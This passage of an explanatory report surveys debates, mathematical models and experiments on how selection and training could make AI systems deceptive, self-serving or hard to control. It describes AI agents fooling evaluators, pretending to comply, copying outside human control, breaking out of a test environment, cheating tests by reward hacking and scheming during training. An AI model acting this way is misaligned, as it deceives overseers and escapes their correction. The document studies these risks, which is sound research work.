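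The two sides also argued about a comparison with the pandemic. The original PNAS article had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. The authors answered that their point was that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes. Neither version of the comparison helps much in judging how near feral AI is.

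### What machine learning selects

A more basic objection, made in Eric Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), is that machine learning selects the wrong kind of thing for the biological comparison to hold. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that fails to keep itself alive stops passing on its genes, so self-preservation is built into everything that evolves. Machine learning selects parameters (the numbers inside a model), architectures and training procedures. Developers keep the ones that do well on the tasks they care about, and the score doesn't include whether any particular system continues to exist.

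Modern AI products also contain nothing that obviously corresponds to an organism. One product may call on dozens of models, each of which runs briefly to do a small job. A training step that produces a bad answer still provides information for adjusting the model, whereas a dead animal contributes nothing further to evolution. Drexler concludes that survival drives like those of animals don't arise by default. Models can still act as though they had such drives, because they learn from text by and about people who want to live and get ahead. He thinks habits picked up by imitation depend on context and are easier to change than drives that are fundamental to a creature.

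Boudry uses this to dismiss talk of deceptive AI. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives in the biological sense because the deception helps its genes to spread. But a language model's future propagation, he says, doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. When a model seems to deceive, in his view, it is continuing a story in which deception would make sense.

Boudry's claim that fooling people doesn't help an AI behaviour spread is too strong. When human raters score a model's answers during training, they reward the answers they believe to be good. An answer that wrongly convinces them gets the same reward as a correct one, and the training strengthens whatever tendency produced it. Hendrycks made the same point when he listed appearing useful among the traits that might spread. Rewarding such answers doesn't give the model a wish to survive, but selection can favour deception without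 one.

Drexler compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. He mainly fears AI systems that become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgement and their ability to run their own lives. Social media feeds already do some of this while working as designed.

His argument about survival is stronger for training than for what happens afterwards. No training score includes the system's continued existence, but nature has no such score either, and animals that stayed alive still left more descendants. Customers and companies keep some AI systems and drop others, and a system that is awkward to remove lasts longer. The next model may also be awkward to remove if the developer trains it on records of what kept customers subscribed, but it probably won't be if the developer starts again from fresh data and tests only for usefulness.

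Drexler also says that the burden of proof favours him, because pessimists must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs stay under control. That argument may work against people who think intelligence itself makes a system seek power, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks, who expects some developers to build well-behaved AI and worries that other AI will outcompete it. To answer him, Drexler would also have to show that safe designs can win customers.

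Boudry's claim that language models will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks them anything already sounds a little dated. One reader replied that AI agents now pursue goals, if only for about an hour at a time. Another pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and called it functional self-preservation. The incident shows that agents can pursue a task well past the limits set for them. A Darwinian explanation would also require that such agents had left more descendants than obedient ones, which one break-in doesn't show.

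### Where the two sides part

Hendrycks's critics and the PNAS paper agree that blind selection among self-copying AIs would be dangerous, even if the AIs were not especially intelligent. They also agree that human control over reproduction is the main safeguard, and that a half-successful attempt to eradicate escaped systems would breed tougher ones.

They disagree about how secure the safeguard is. It is unclear whether selection for ability weakens human control even when developers also select for obedience. Researchers could test this by giving models of different ability the same amount of obedience training and counting how often each evades supervision. It is also unclear, except to the developers of each product, how much a system's success with users affects the training of its successors, since outsiders mostly don't have this information.

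The sides also disagree about how close today's AI is to an ecosystem, and they have no common way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that can't evolve by itself may be able to once it has tools, memory and permission to start new copies. An escaped system would also have to find computing power, make copies that differ, and survive attempts to delete it. If it did, the outcome would depend on whether defenders with domesticated AI could find and remove copies faster than new ones appeared.

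## What mathematical models of AI evolution show

Tyler Cowen called for a model in April 2023, in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Hendrycks had put the probability of catastrophe above 80%, and Cowen couldn't see how verbal arguments supported such a figure when evolutionary biology and economics are full of models. He wanted a model to include two features. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs should evolve to please, for a while at least. Cowen doubted that this would favour ruthlessness, because he wouldn't hire a ruthless assistant himself. The second is that people can write contracts that tie an AI's rewards to its work, as employers do with staff. If AIs shirked completely despite such contracts, people would stop investing in them.

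Two models from 2026 partly meet this demand. In Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, humans decide which AIs multiply, so an AI benefits from pleasing them. In Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence, humans help the AI systems that have helped them, which works much like a contract. Both models reach gloomier conclusions than Cowen hoped for, mostly because of a few assumptions in each.

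### AIs that design their successors

Harris starts from the standard biological model, in which each type of organism has a fitness and its offspring sometimes mutate into other types. Without mutation, average fitness can only rise. This follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself, and the biologist Ronald Fisher proved a version of it in 1930. Mutation can make average fitness fall. A population on a tall, narrow peak of fitness can lose to one on a lower, broader plateau, because most mutants from the narrow peak are much less fit. Biologists have confirmed this in experiments with viruses.

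Self-designing AI is even further from Fisher's case. A mutation changes a little DNA, and a later one can change it back, but an AI might write a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore describes AI evolution as a walk along an infinite branching tree. Each point on the tree is a possible program, each branch leads to a successor that the program might design, and no path ever returns to an earlier program. The amount of program n that runs in the next generation is

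yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of parent program m running now, Qₙₘ is the chance that m designs n, and fₘ is the computing power that humans give to m's successors. The sum runs over all possible parents, though each program on a tree has only one. Humans choose f, but Q depends only on the programs.

A program's long-run success depends less on its own fitness than on its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose one AI has fitness 3 but designs only successors of fitness 1, while a rival has fitness 1 but designs successors of fitness 1.2, whose own successors also have fitness 1.2. The first AI's line triples once and then stops growing. The rival's line overtakes it after seven more generations and makes up 93% of the total after twenty.

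Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness falls, because selection has no competing programs to act on. Harris admits that it would be odd for a capable AI to design a worse successor, but a temporarily worse design might be a necessary step towards a much better one.

He then finds two conditions that together make fitness rise. The first is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and can only produce copies of itself. The second is that no reachable program has fitness above some ceiling f*. Under both conditions, average fitness converges to f*, and nearly all running programs end up with fitness close to f*.

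To see why, pick a threshold growth rate slightly below f*. Locked copies above the threshold outgrow everything else, because the other programs either start at or below it or are unlocked and lose a share η of their offspring to the locked group, which brings their growth down to the threshold or lower. So the locked copies above the threshold take over, however close to f* it is. The share η can be tiny, provided it's the same for every program.

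Under a weaker condition, that every program has a chance η of designing something at least as fit as itself, average fitness may rise and fall forever. Its geometric mean over time can't stay below η × f*, where f* is the fitness ceiling, but if η is 0.1, this bound is only a tenth of the ceiling.

Developers would achieve something like locking by storing every model unchanged and letting old versions keep competing for computing power. Retiring old models for good would break the condition. The ceiling on fitness also matters, because without it each new design could be so much fitter than everything before it that it vastly outnumbered the locked copies, while most of its own successors failed. Failures could then remain a large part of the population even as average fitness rose sharply.

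None of this helps people unless fitter programs are also more useful to them. Harris shows that if expected usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, it converges to its value at f*. But even if nearly all programs are good, that is little reassurance if a single bad one can cause a catastrophe.

### When fooling the evaluators pays

To study deception, Harris splits each program's fitness into two parts that add up:

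f = f_C + f_D

The part f_C comes from real capability, and f_D comes from fooling the people who allocate computing power. Each program passes on its capability and its deception strategy independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Given locking and a ceiling, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, because the total can't reach its maximum if either part is below its own.

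Suppose capability can earn an AI up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 2 more. A fully capable honest AI has fitness 10 and an equally capable deceptive one has 12, so the ratio of deceptive to honest AIs grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, or about 95 over 25 generations. So Cowen was right that AIs will evolve to please people if people choose which ones to copy. But an AI can please people by doing good work or by making bad work look good, and in this model selection favours doing both.

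Harris assumes that deception increases fitness when he lets f_D be positive, so the theorem doesn't show that it does. Evaluators who were strict enough, like the auditors in the worked example on cutting corners, would make f_D negative, and selection would then favour honesty. The result also depends on the independence assumption. If an AI had to give up 3 units' worth of capability to gain 2 units of fitness by deception, the deceptive AI would have fitness 9 and the honest one would win.

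Harris proposes keeping fitness bounded and basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Fooling people would then no longer help an AI reproduce. He accepts that AIs might still find ways to score well without being useful, and claims only that the pressure to deceive human evaluators would weaken, which is probably right. But much of what people want from AI, such as honest advice about a marriage or a business, has no objective score.

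The remedy also depends on how well the score tracks what people want. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models as bundles of "beliefs". Each belief had a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world, and models with better scores left more descendants. In the simplest version, about 10% of beliefs are harmful but score well if scores and values correlate at 0.8, compared with 25% if there is no correlation. Even at 0.8, selection could spread some of these beliefs through the whole population.

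Eicher then tried several fixes. Evaluators that got better at detecting harm reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Tests that kept changing to target common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered the models' true value. Only the combination of improving evaluators, changing tests and mutation reduced deception, by 8.7 points, and raised true value without significantly lowering scores. The beliefs are abstract numbers, so the percentages don't apply to real models. But the simulation works the same whether the examiner is a person or a program, which suggests that replacing people with an automated test helps only if the test tracks true value well.

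A bad target does more damage when AIs search for their own improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their coexistence paper, compares several ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In their example, natural selection alone takes 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss of growth. An AI that makes five variants of itself each generation, keeps the best one and learns further takes about four.

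That speed helps only if the evaluator has the right target. If the target is wrong, the AI reaches it just as quickly, and making more variants gets it there sooner. Its score improves throughout, so the evaluator can't detect the error from the score. In this model, selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population because a better-behaved lineage is still present and outgrows the misguided one, but the correction can be extremely slow when the error is small. Harris's objective criteria would therefore need regular checks against results outside the test.

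### Helping humans as insurance

In Harris's model, humans control all the computing power. Lo and Zhao ask what happens as AI systems become able to keep themselves going. They study lineages, such as all the running copies of one model family. The copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect all of them at once.

In each generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, an *aligned* copy spends a fraction c of its income on providing a service to humans, while a *self-directed* copy spends all of its income on making more copies. Like Hendrycks's "selfish", both terms describe behaviour, not intentions. Self-directed copies multiply faster in every normal generation, so it seems they should win.

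*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a simpler case that shows why they may not win. In 80% of generations, only the copies of an agent that complete a task reproduce. In the other 20%, only the copies that follow a rule of conduct instead reproduce. All copies in a generation face the same conditions. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time, but if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct.

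The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If each successful copy leaves two descendants, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, while one that splits its copies equally doesn't grow. Investors diversify for the same reason, since one total loss wipes out all earlier gains.

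In Lo and Zhao's model, the rare bad generation is a shock that disables every copy in the lineage. It occurs with probability p. Humans then restore each aligned copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they target their help perfectly, and if it is ½ they help everyone equally. The lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself. Its long-run growth rate is

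I(x) = p log[(1 − s)H + A + (2s − 1)Hx] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cx)]

where x is the share of copies that behave in the aligned way, H is the human capacity to restore copies, A is the lineage's own capacity, and m is the number of copies that a self-directed copy leaves in a normal generation. The two logarithms describe growth in a shock and in a normal generation. Helping humans raises the one and lowers the other, and the aligned share that maximises growth is

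x* = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − s) + A/H]/(2s − 1)

with x* set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number and to 1 if it gives more than 1. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance. The rest is protection that the lineage gets without helping anyone, either because humans restore self-directed copies by mistake or because the lineage restores its own.

Suppose the chance of a shock is 2% per generation, helping carries a 10% penalty, and m = 1.5. Suppose also that only humans can restore anything, that they target perfectly, and that they leave one working copy for each one they restore. The formula then gives x* = 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

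| Aligned share of copies | Growth in a normal generation | Left after a shock | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Nothing | None, because the first shock ends the lineage |
| 20% | 47% | 20% of copies | 41% |
| 100% | 35% | All copies | 34% |

The entirely self-directed lineage does best until a shock comes, but it has an 87% chance of meeting one within 100 generations. The mixed lineage does slightly worse in normal generations but survives the shock. However, selection favours only as much helpfulness as this protection justifies, which here leaves 80% of the copies serving themselves.

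### The two thresholds

Alignment disappears if human targeting is too inaccurate. Even when a lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours some alignment only if

s > [(1 − p)c + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p]

In the example this is 0.118/0.138, so humans must decide correctly more than 85.5% of the time. Below that, self-directed copies get so much help by mistake that the insurance isn't worth having.

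Alignment also disappears if the lineage can restore itself too well. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours some alignment only if

A/H < p/[(1 − p)c]

which is about 0.20 in the example. The AI doesn't have to match human repair capacity to stop needing people, because a fifth of it is enough. The two problems also add up. If targeting is 95% accurate and A/H is 0.05, both well on the safe side, the aligned share is only 9%.

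Lo and Zhao describe two ways a lineage could cross the autonomy threshold. One is to spend income on its own repair capacity instead of on serving humans, and selection favours whichever use of income buys more protection. At 95% accuracy, with H equal to 1, a unit of income spent on helping humans buys 9 units of restoration. Once a unit spent on self-repair buys more than that, the aligned share drops to zero at once.

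Growth in the AI population can have the same effect if people can restore only a fixed number of copies. For example, if A/H starts at 0.05 and the AI population grows fivefold, the ratio reaches 0.25 and alignment vanishes without any new technology. But this applies only when each repair serves one copy. A software patch can serve a million copies as easily as one, so population growth would not dilute its effect.

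These thresholds also assume that humans only repair AI and never pay it. If people also reward useful behaviour in normal generations, alignment can be profitable with or without shocks. With a 10% cost of helping and 95% accuracy, a bonus of about 11% of normal income makes helping profitable for every copy. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting replacing kinship. This part of their model is the closest to Cowen's contracts, and its result is much more favourable. Since customers already pay for AI services, a model without such payments omits a large part of the present situation.

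The insurance argument also depends on copies of the same lineage choosing independently, so that some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao examine the opposite extreme, where all copies of a lineage make the same choice in each generation. The lineage then can't hedge, so selection favours either complete alignment or none. In the example, the autonomy threshold under perfect targeting falls from about 0.20 to less than 0.006. If the lineage can't restore itself, the required accuracy rises from 85.5% to 99.4%. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because copies with the same weights may well behave alike, and the shared weights are part of the reason they fail together in the first place.

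### Why targeting is a public good

Finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes time and money. If the resulting alignment benefits everybody, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good. Lo and Zhao model the problem with two types of people, those who pay to target their help and those who help AI systems indiscriminately. When both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the people who target their help have fewer descendants and eventually disappear.

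A private benefit for those who target can reverse this, but only if enough people already target. Suppose careful people are 95% accurate and everyone else helps at random. In the example above, selection favours alignment only if at least 79% of the population is careful. Below that level, targeting takes effort and brings careful people no benefit, so their numbers fall further. Above it, alignment starts to appear, and once there is enough of it for the benefit to outweigh the effort, targeting can spread on its own.

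The free-rider problem is real, but this model of it is too slow and too biological to be a forecast, since it passes careful behaviour from parents to children while AI generations last between three months and a year. In practice, firms, insurers and regulators would do most of the evaluating, and governments could tax everyone to pay for it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result, but whether such institutions could work is a policy question outside the model.

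### Why harsh penalties can favour pretence

People can also restrict AI systems that misbehave, for example by denying them computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a penalty, leaving out shocks and rewards. The first type openly serves itself. The second complies, which slows its replication by 10%. The third only pretends to comply, which slows its replication by 15%, and the fourth copies itself outside human control, which slows it by 20%. Humans misjudge the first two types 10% of the time, but the other two always escape the penalty. The table shows how fast each type multiplies relative to an unpenalised AI that helps nobody.

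| Type of AI | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 30% | Penalty of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Pretends to comply | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escapes human control | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

When the penalty is weak, the best strategy is to be openly self-serving. Honest compliance is best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. At 90%, pretence is best, because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake, and the punishment is now very severe.

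The upper limit comes from the assumed error rate and the assumption that pretence always works. If humans misjudged only 5% of cases, or if pretending carried a 20% disadvantage instead of 15%, compliance would beat pretence and escape at every penalty, even a total ban. So the example gives no general reason to prefer mild penalties. It is a better argument for accurate evaluation, which matters more as penalties get harsher.

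Penalties also work only while people can enforce them. Suppose humans lose control over copying and then restore AI systems indiscriminately. If helping costs 5% of income and AI systems go through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned copies to self-directed ones falls by a factor of about 13 in that time.

### When alignment is favoured but insufficient

Selection sets the aligned share by what is good for the AI lineage, and people may need much more than that. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If they can grow without limit, human survival requires an aligned share above

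harm/(benefit + harm)

where the benefit comes from one unit of aligned activity and the harm from one unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, more than half of AI activity must be aligned. In the case with 95% accuracy and some self-repair, selection favoured only 9%. That would be enough only if a helpful act did at least ten times as much good as a self-directed act did harm. Otherwise, and if AI can outgrow the human population without help, the number of humans eventually falls towards zero.

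In the model, if AI depends entirely on people for repair, humans can recover from a decline. Fewer people restore fewer systems, so shocks shrink the AI population and the human population grows again. If AI can repair itself, human decline can lead to further decline, because fewer people can offer less help and the AI has less reason to earn it. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred, humans escaped this spiral within ten human generations in 52% of runs. Of the two runs the paper compares, the one in which humans escaped had more early shocks, which slowed the AI's growth while alignment was still too low.

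These conclusions rely on the assumption that everything an AI does for its own growth harms people. But an AI earns income by selling something, and its customers presumably gain from it. If self-directed activity were harmless on balance, the required share would be zero. The model can't be used to test whether it is harmless, because AI's effect on human numbers is one of the model's assumptions, and the model includes no production or trade.

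### The missing measurements

Nobody knows the values needed to make a forecast with either model. Lo and Zhao have no record of shared failures that would permanently destroy a lineage unless someone restored it, so p is a guess. So are their example values for how much a helper loses by helping, how accurately help is targeted, and the two repair capacities. All these values are per training cycle, so the favoured share also depends on what counts as a cycle.

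To see how much this matters, they drew 400,000 random combinations from wide ranges of values, assuming no self-repair and no payments in normal times. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. With a reward of 20% of normal income, the figure was 36.4%, and with more favourable ranges for shocks, accuracy, costs and the required share combined, it was 99.7%. These percentages mostly show that the result depends on the values chosen, and they are not probabilities of survival.

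Harris doesn't estimate the chance of a locked copy or the gain from deception either. His model also leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of code from different systems, and AIs that adjust their designs to how people behave. Neither his model nor Lo and Zhao's includes rival developers deciding how much safety to skip, which a separate family of race models covers. The gain from deception is probably the easiest of the missing quantities to measure. Researchers could show evaluators honest and misleading answers of equal real quality and count how often they reward each kind.

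## What experiments and deployed systems show

The mathematical models had to assume how much an AI gains by cutting corners or deceiving people. Experiments can measure this, at least in small artificial markets. The four experiments below study different processes. In some, a population changes because some agents are copied and others are removed. In others, a single agent learns from its defeats, or a developer trains a model on a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. Any of these processes can make AI behave worse under competition, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

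### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of selection over a population. Twenty agents sell answers to arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model reads before each task.

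An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it pays a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, there is no fine for errors, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program replaces it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors and having Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model knows about the payments, and the agents get no feedback and remember nothing, so none of them can be scheming.

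The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent broke even at 80% accuracy in one and at 100 tokens per answer in the other. The original agents got 37% of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost a little over 200 units per round in either market and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds each.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
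|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding agents (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations, while one in the token market contained the line "Silence is mandatory". The average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units in the last round.

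Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it is correlated with token use, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. The experimenters had switched off Claude's extended thinking, so the model could do long multiplication only by writing out the steps, and a prompt that saved tokens also made it guess. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high without selection, so it comes from the model rather than the market.

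Pilgrim and colleagues picked this task because they already knew about the link. Access to a pocket calculator would have broken it. The experiment therefore shows how selection on one trait can ruin another, but not how often this happens, or whether traits people pay for, such as programming skill, are linked in the same way to traits people fear.

In the neutral condition (third column), the program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents, so nothing about an agent affected its chances of being removed or copied. Any systematic change must then come from the transmission term of the Price equation. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, probably because Claude tends to make a prompt more elaborate when rewriting it.

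This drift was not statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 before correction), but with only ten runs, it could still be real. If it is, it could account for about half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market, though accuracy there still ended significantly above the neutral level. The token market result is more convincing, because selection lowered accuracy there even though any drift would have raised it.

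Careful agents won easily where errors cost money, but in the token market they could win only if they could be careful in under 100 tokens. The careful agents that lost there weren't beaten by deception, since an agent that guesses isn't lying. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the useless agents that use few tokens to the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicted, but few customers would keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times in ten. The comparison works best for jobs where the customer can't or doesn't check the answer.

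### The same rules with different models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an older experiment that varied the model instead of the payments. Twelve agents play a game in which a donor gives away part of its wealth and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gets rich if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own money. Donors can see how generous the recipient was in the previous round. After twelve rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasts ten generations.

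With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth increased over the generations, though only in three of five runs. With GPT-4o it fell slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it sometimes rose and then crashed. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened by donating 62% of its wealth and gave less to partners who had been stingy, while a GPT-4o agent opened with 6%. In the three Claude runs where wealth increased, first-generation agents donated at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails to develop when initial donations are below some threshold, though five runs are weak evidence for this.

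When donors could also pay to destroy a recipient's wealth, Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and made everybody poorer. Claude agents hardly ever did, and their populations became richer than before.

This experiment mixed selection with learning, because the agents knew that the best half would survive and newcomers studied the winners. It also had no neutral condition. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so Claude's habits in writing strategies may explain part of the rise. These models are now long out of date, but the contrast with the arithmetic market is still useful. Pilgrim and colleagues reversed the outcome there by changing the payments while keeping the same model, whereas Vallinder and Hughes got opposite trends from different models under the same payments. A forecast based only on the incentives, or only on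 the models, could easily get the direction wrong.

### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied AI bidders that learn on the job, much as a salesperson does. Two bidders compete for a contract. A client chooses between them using only what they say, and an auditor who knows their true costs and abilities counts the falsehoods. GPT-4o plays both the client and the auditor. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise to meet both limits.

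After a session, the first bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once, and nothing gets copied or removed, so this is learning by one agent. It therefore can't test the claim by Ying and colleagues that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a game theory term for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common.

The experiment used six models. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the bidders won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewrite and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The drift towards deception is real in this setting, but the bidders were already very dishonest before the rewrite, when they told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. Afterwards they did so in 90% to 98%.

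The win rates are also hard to interpret. Before the rewrite, the average first bidder won about 6% of contracts and the average second bidder about 2%. Most contracts seem to have gone to nobody, and the paper doesn't explain why, so part of the later improvement may come from learning to make an acceptable bid at all.

Ying and colleagues told some bidders to win by credible means and others to win by deception. Gemini won every contract when guided towards honesty, and Kimi won 90% when guided towards deception. But the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40% of the honesty-guided Gemini's turns. All bidders in this test also had standing permission to misrepresent themselves, including those told to win by credible means. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an honest bidder could have won, because it didn't include one.

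The evidence for deception's advantage is that its lessons transferred better. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract when guided by lessons from deception and 67% when guided by lessons from honesty. However, the client couldn't check any claim and never found out whether the shop opened on time, and honest sellers in real markets rely on buyers being able to do both. Letting the client see each bidder's record on past jobs would make the test much fairer and wouldn't be hard.

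### Training on applause

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

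This is training on a proxy. It involves some selection, because it discards the losing message, but no population of agents competes and no seller goes out of business.

In the best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation, which rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The table gives the shares that GPT-4o flagged as harmful before and after training with text feedback.

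| Flagged by GPT-4o | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

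Nine of the ten figures rose, though most of the changes were small. Qwen, for example, produced about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell. El and Zou's summary pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation, even though these results come from different models.

A repeat of all the experiments used an audience described by age, income and education instead of short biographies. Misleading pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly, so the effect depends partly on the audience.

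Honest pitches could clearly win here, since they produced most of the gain from training. The trained Llama beat the original in 55.9% of simulated sales contests, 5.9 points better than chance. Only 2.6% of its pitches were misleading. Even if all of those had won, they would have added at most 1.3 points. The rest of the gain came from pitches in which GPT-4o found nothing wrong. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. So the model mostly learned to sell better, and became slightly more dishonest as a by-product. A firm that wanted to could probably filter out the misleading pitches and keep most of the extra sales.

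### Copying a cheat that failed

In all four experiments, success in the game helps determine which behaviour spreads. Agents that can see each other's work may also copy behaviour that failed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round with no example to follow. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated.

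Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Agents were also given a new problem with no examples in view. Of those that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

This complicates the worked example in which auditors withdraw agents that cut corners. Cheating can spread by imitation even when it earns nothing, as long as other agents can read the record of it. Auditors would have to hide that record as well as punish the cheating.

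### How training favours some motivations over others

Commercial AI goes through its most intense selection during training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to work out which motivations this selection favours. They start with "cognitive patterns", the computations inside a model that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence during training if the behaviour it leads to is rewarded. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions expected to bring about a particular result. They use the word only to predict behaviour and don't claim that anything inside the model looks like a desire.

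Suppose a developer trains a coding model on 100 tasks and rewards it for passing tests, but the tests for five tasks wrongly reject correct code. A model that tries to write correct code passes 95 tasks, while one that tries to pass the tests, whatever they check, passes all 100, so training favours the second motivation. The two models may write identical programs for the other 95 tasks, and a developer who looks only at those programs can't tell the models apart.

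Models with very different motivations can be equally good at getting rewarded. A model may care about reward itself, or about whatever makes developers keep and deploy it. Mallen and Shlegeris call such models fitness-seekers. A schemer has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training because it needs to be deployed to pursue that goal. Another model may have a patchwork of narrow habits that together happen to earn full reward. These models act alike in training but could act very differently afterwards. A schemer would probably seek lasting power, while a model with a patchwork of habits might carry on as before.

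The motivation developers want, such as following their instructions, is at a disadvantage wherever breaking the instructions earns more reward. This part of Mallen and Shlegeris's account supports pessimists, but they also give two reasons why the intended motivation need not lose. Training doesn't fully optimise behaviour, and it can't reward something the model never tries. Many current models probably finish training without discovering forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text.

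Developers also test a model after training and return to training if they dislike the results. They can, for example, offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward takes the offer and is detected, while one that cares about being deployed declines. Such tests therefore remove crude reward-seekers but may leave subtler ones, much as the imperfect tests in the example with 1,000 variants left hidden selfishness. A less obvious remedy is to change the training instructions to permit whatever the reward favours, so that the model can follow them without losing reward.

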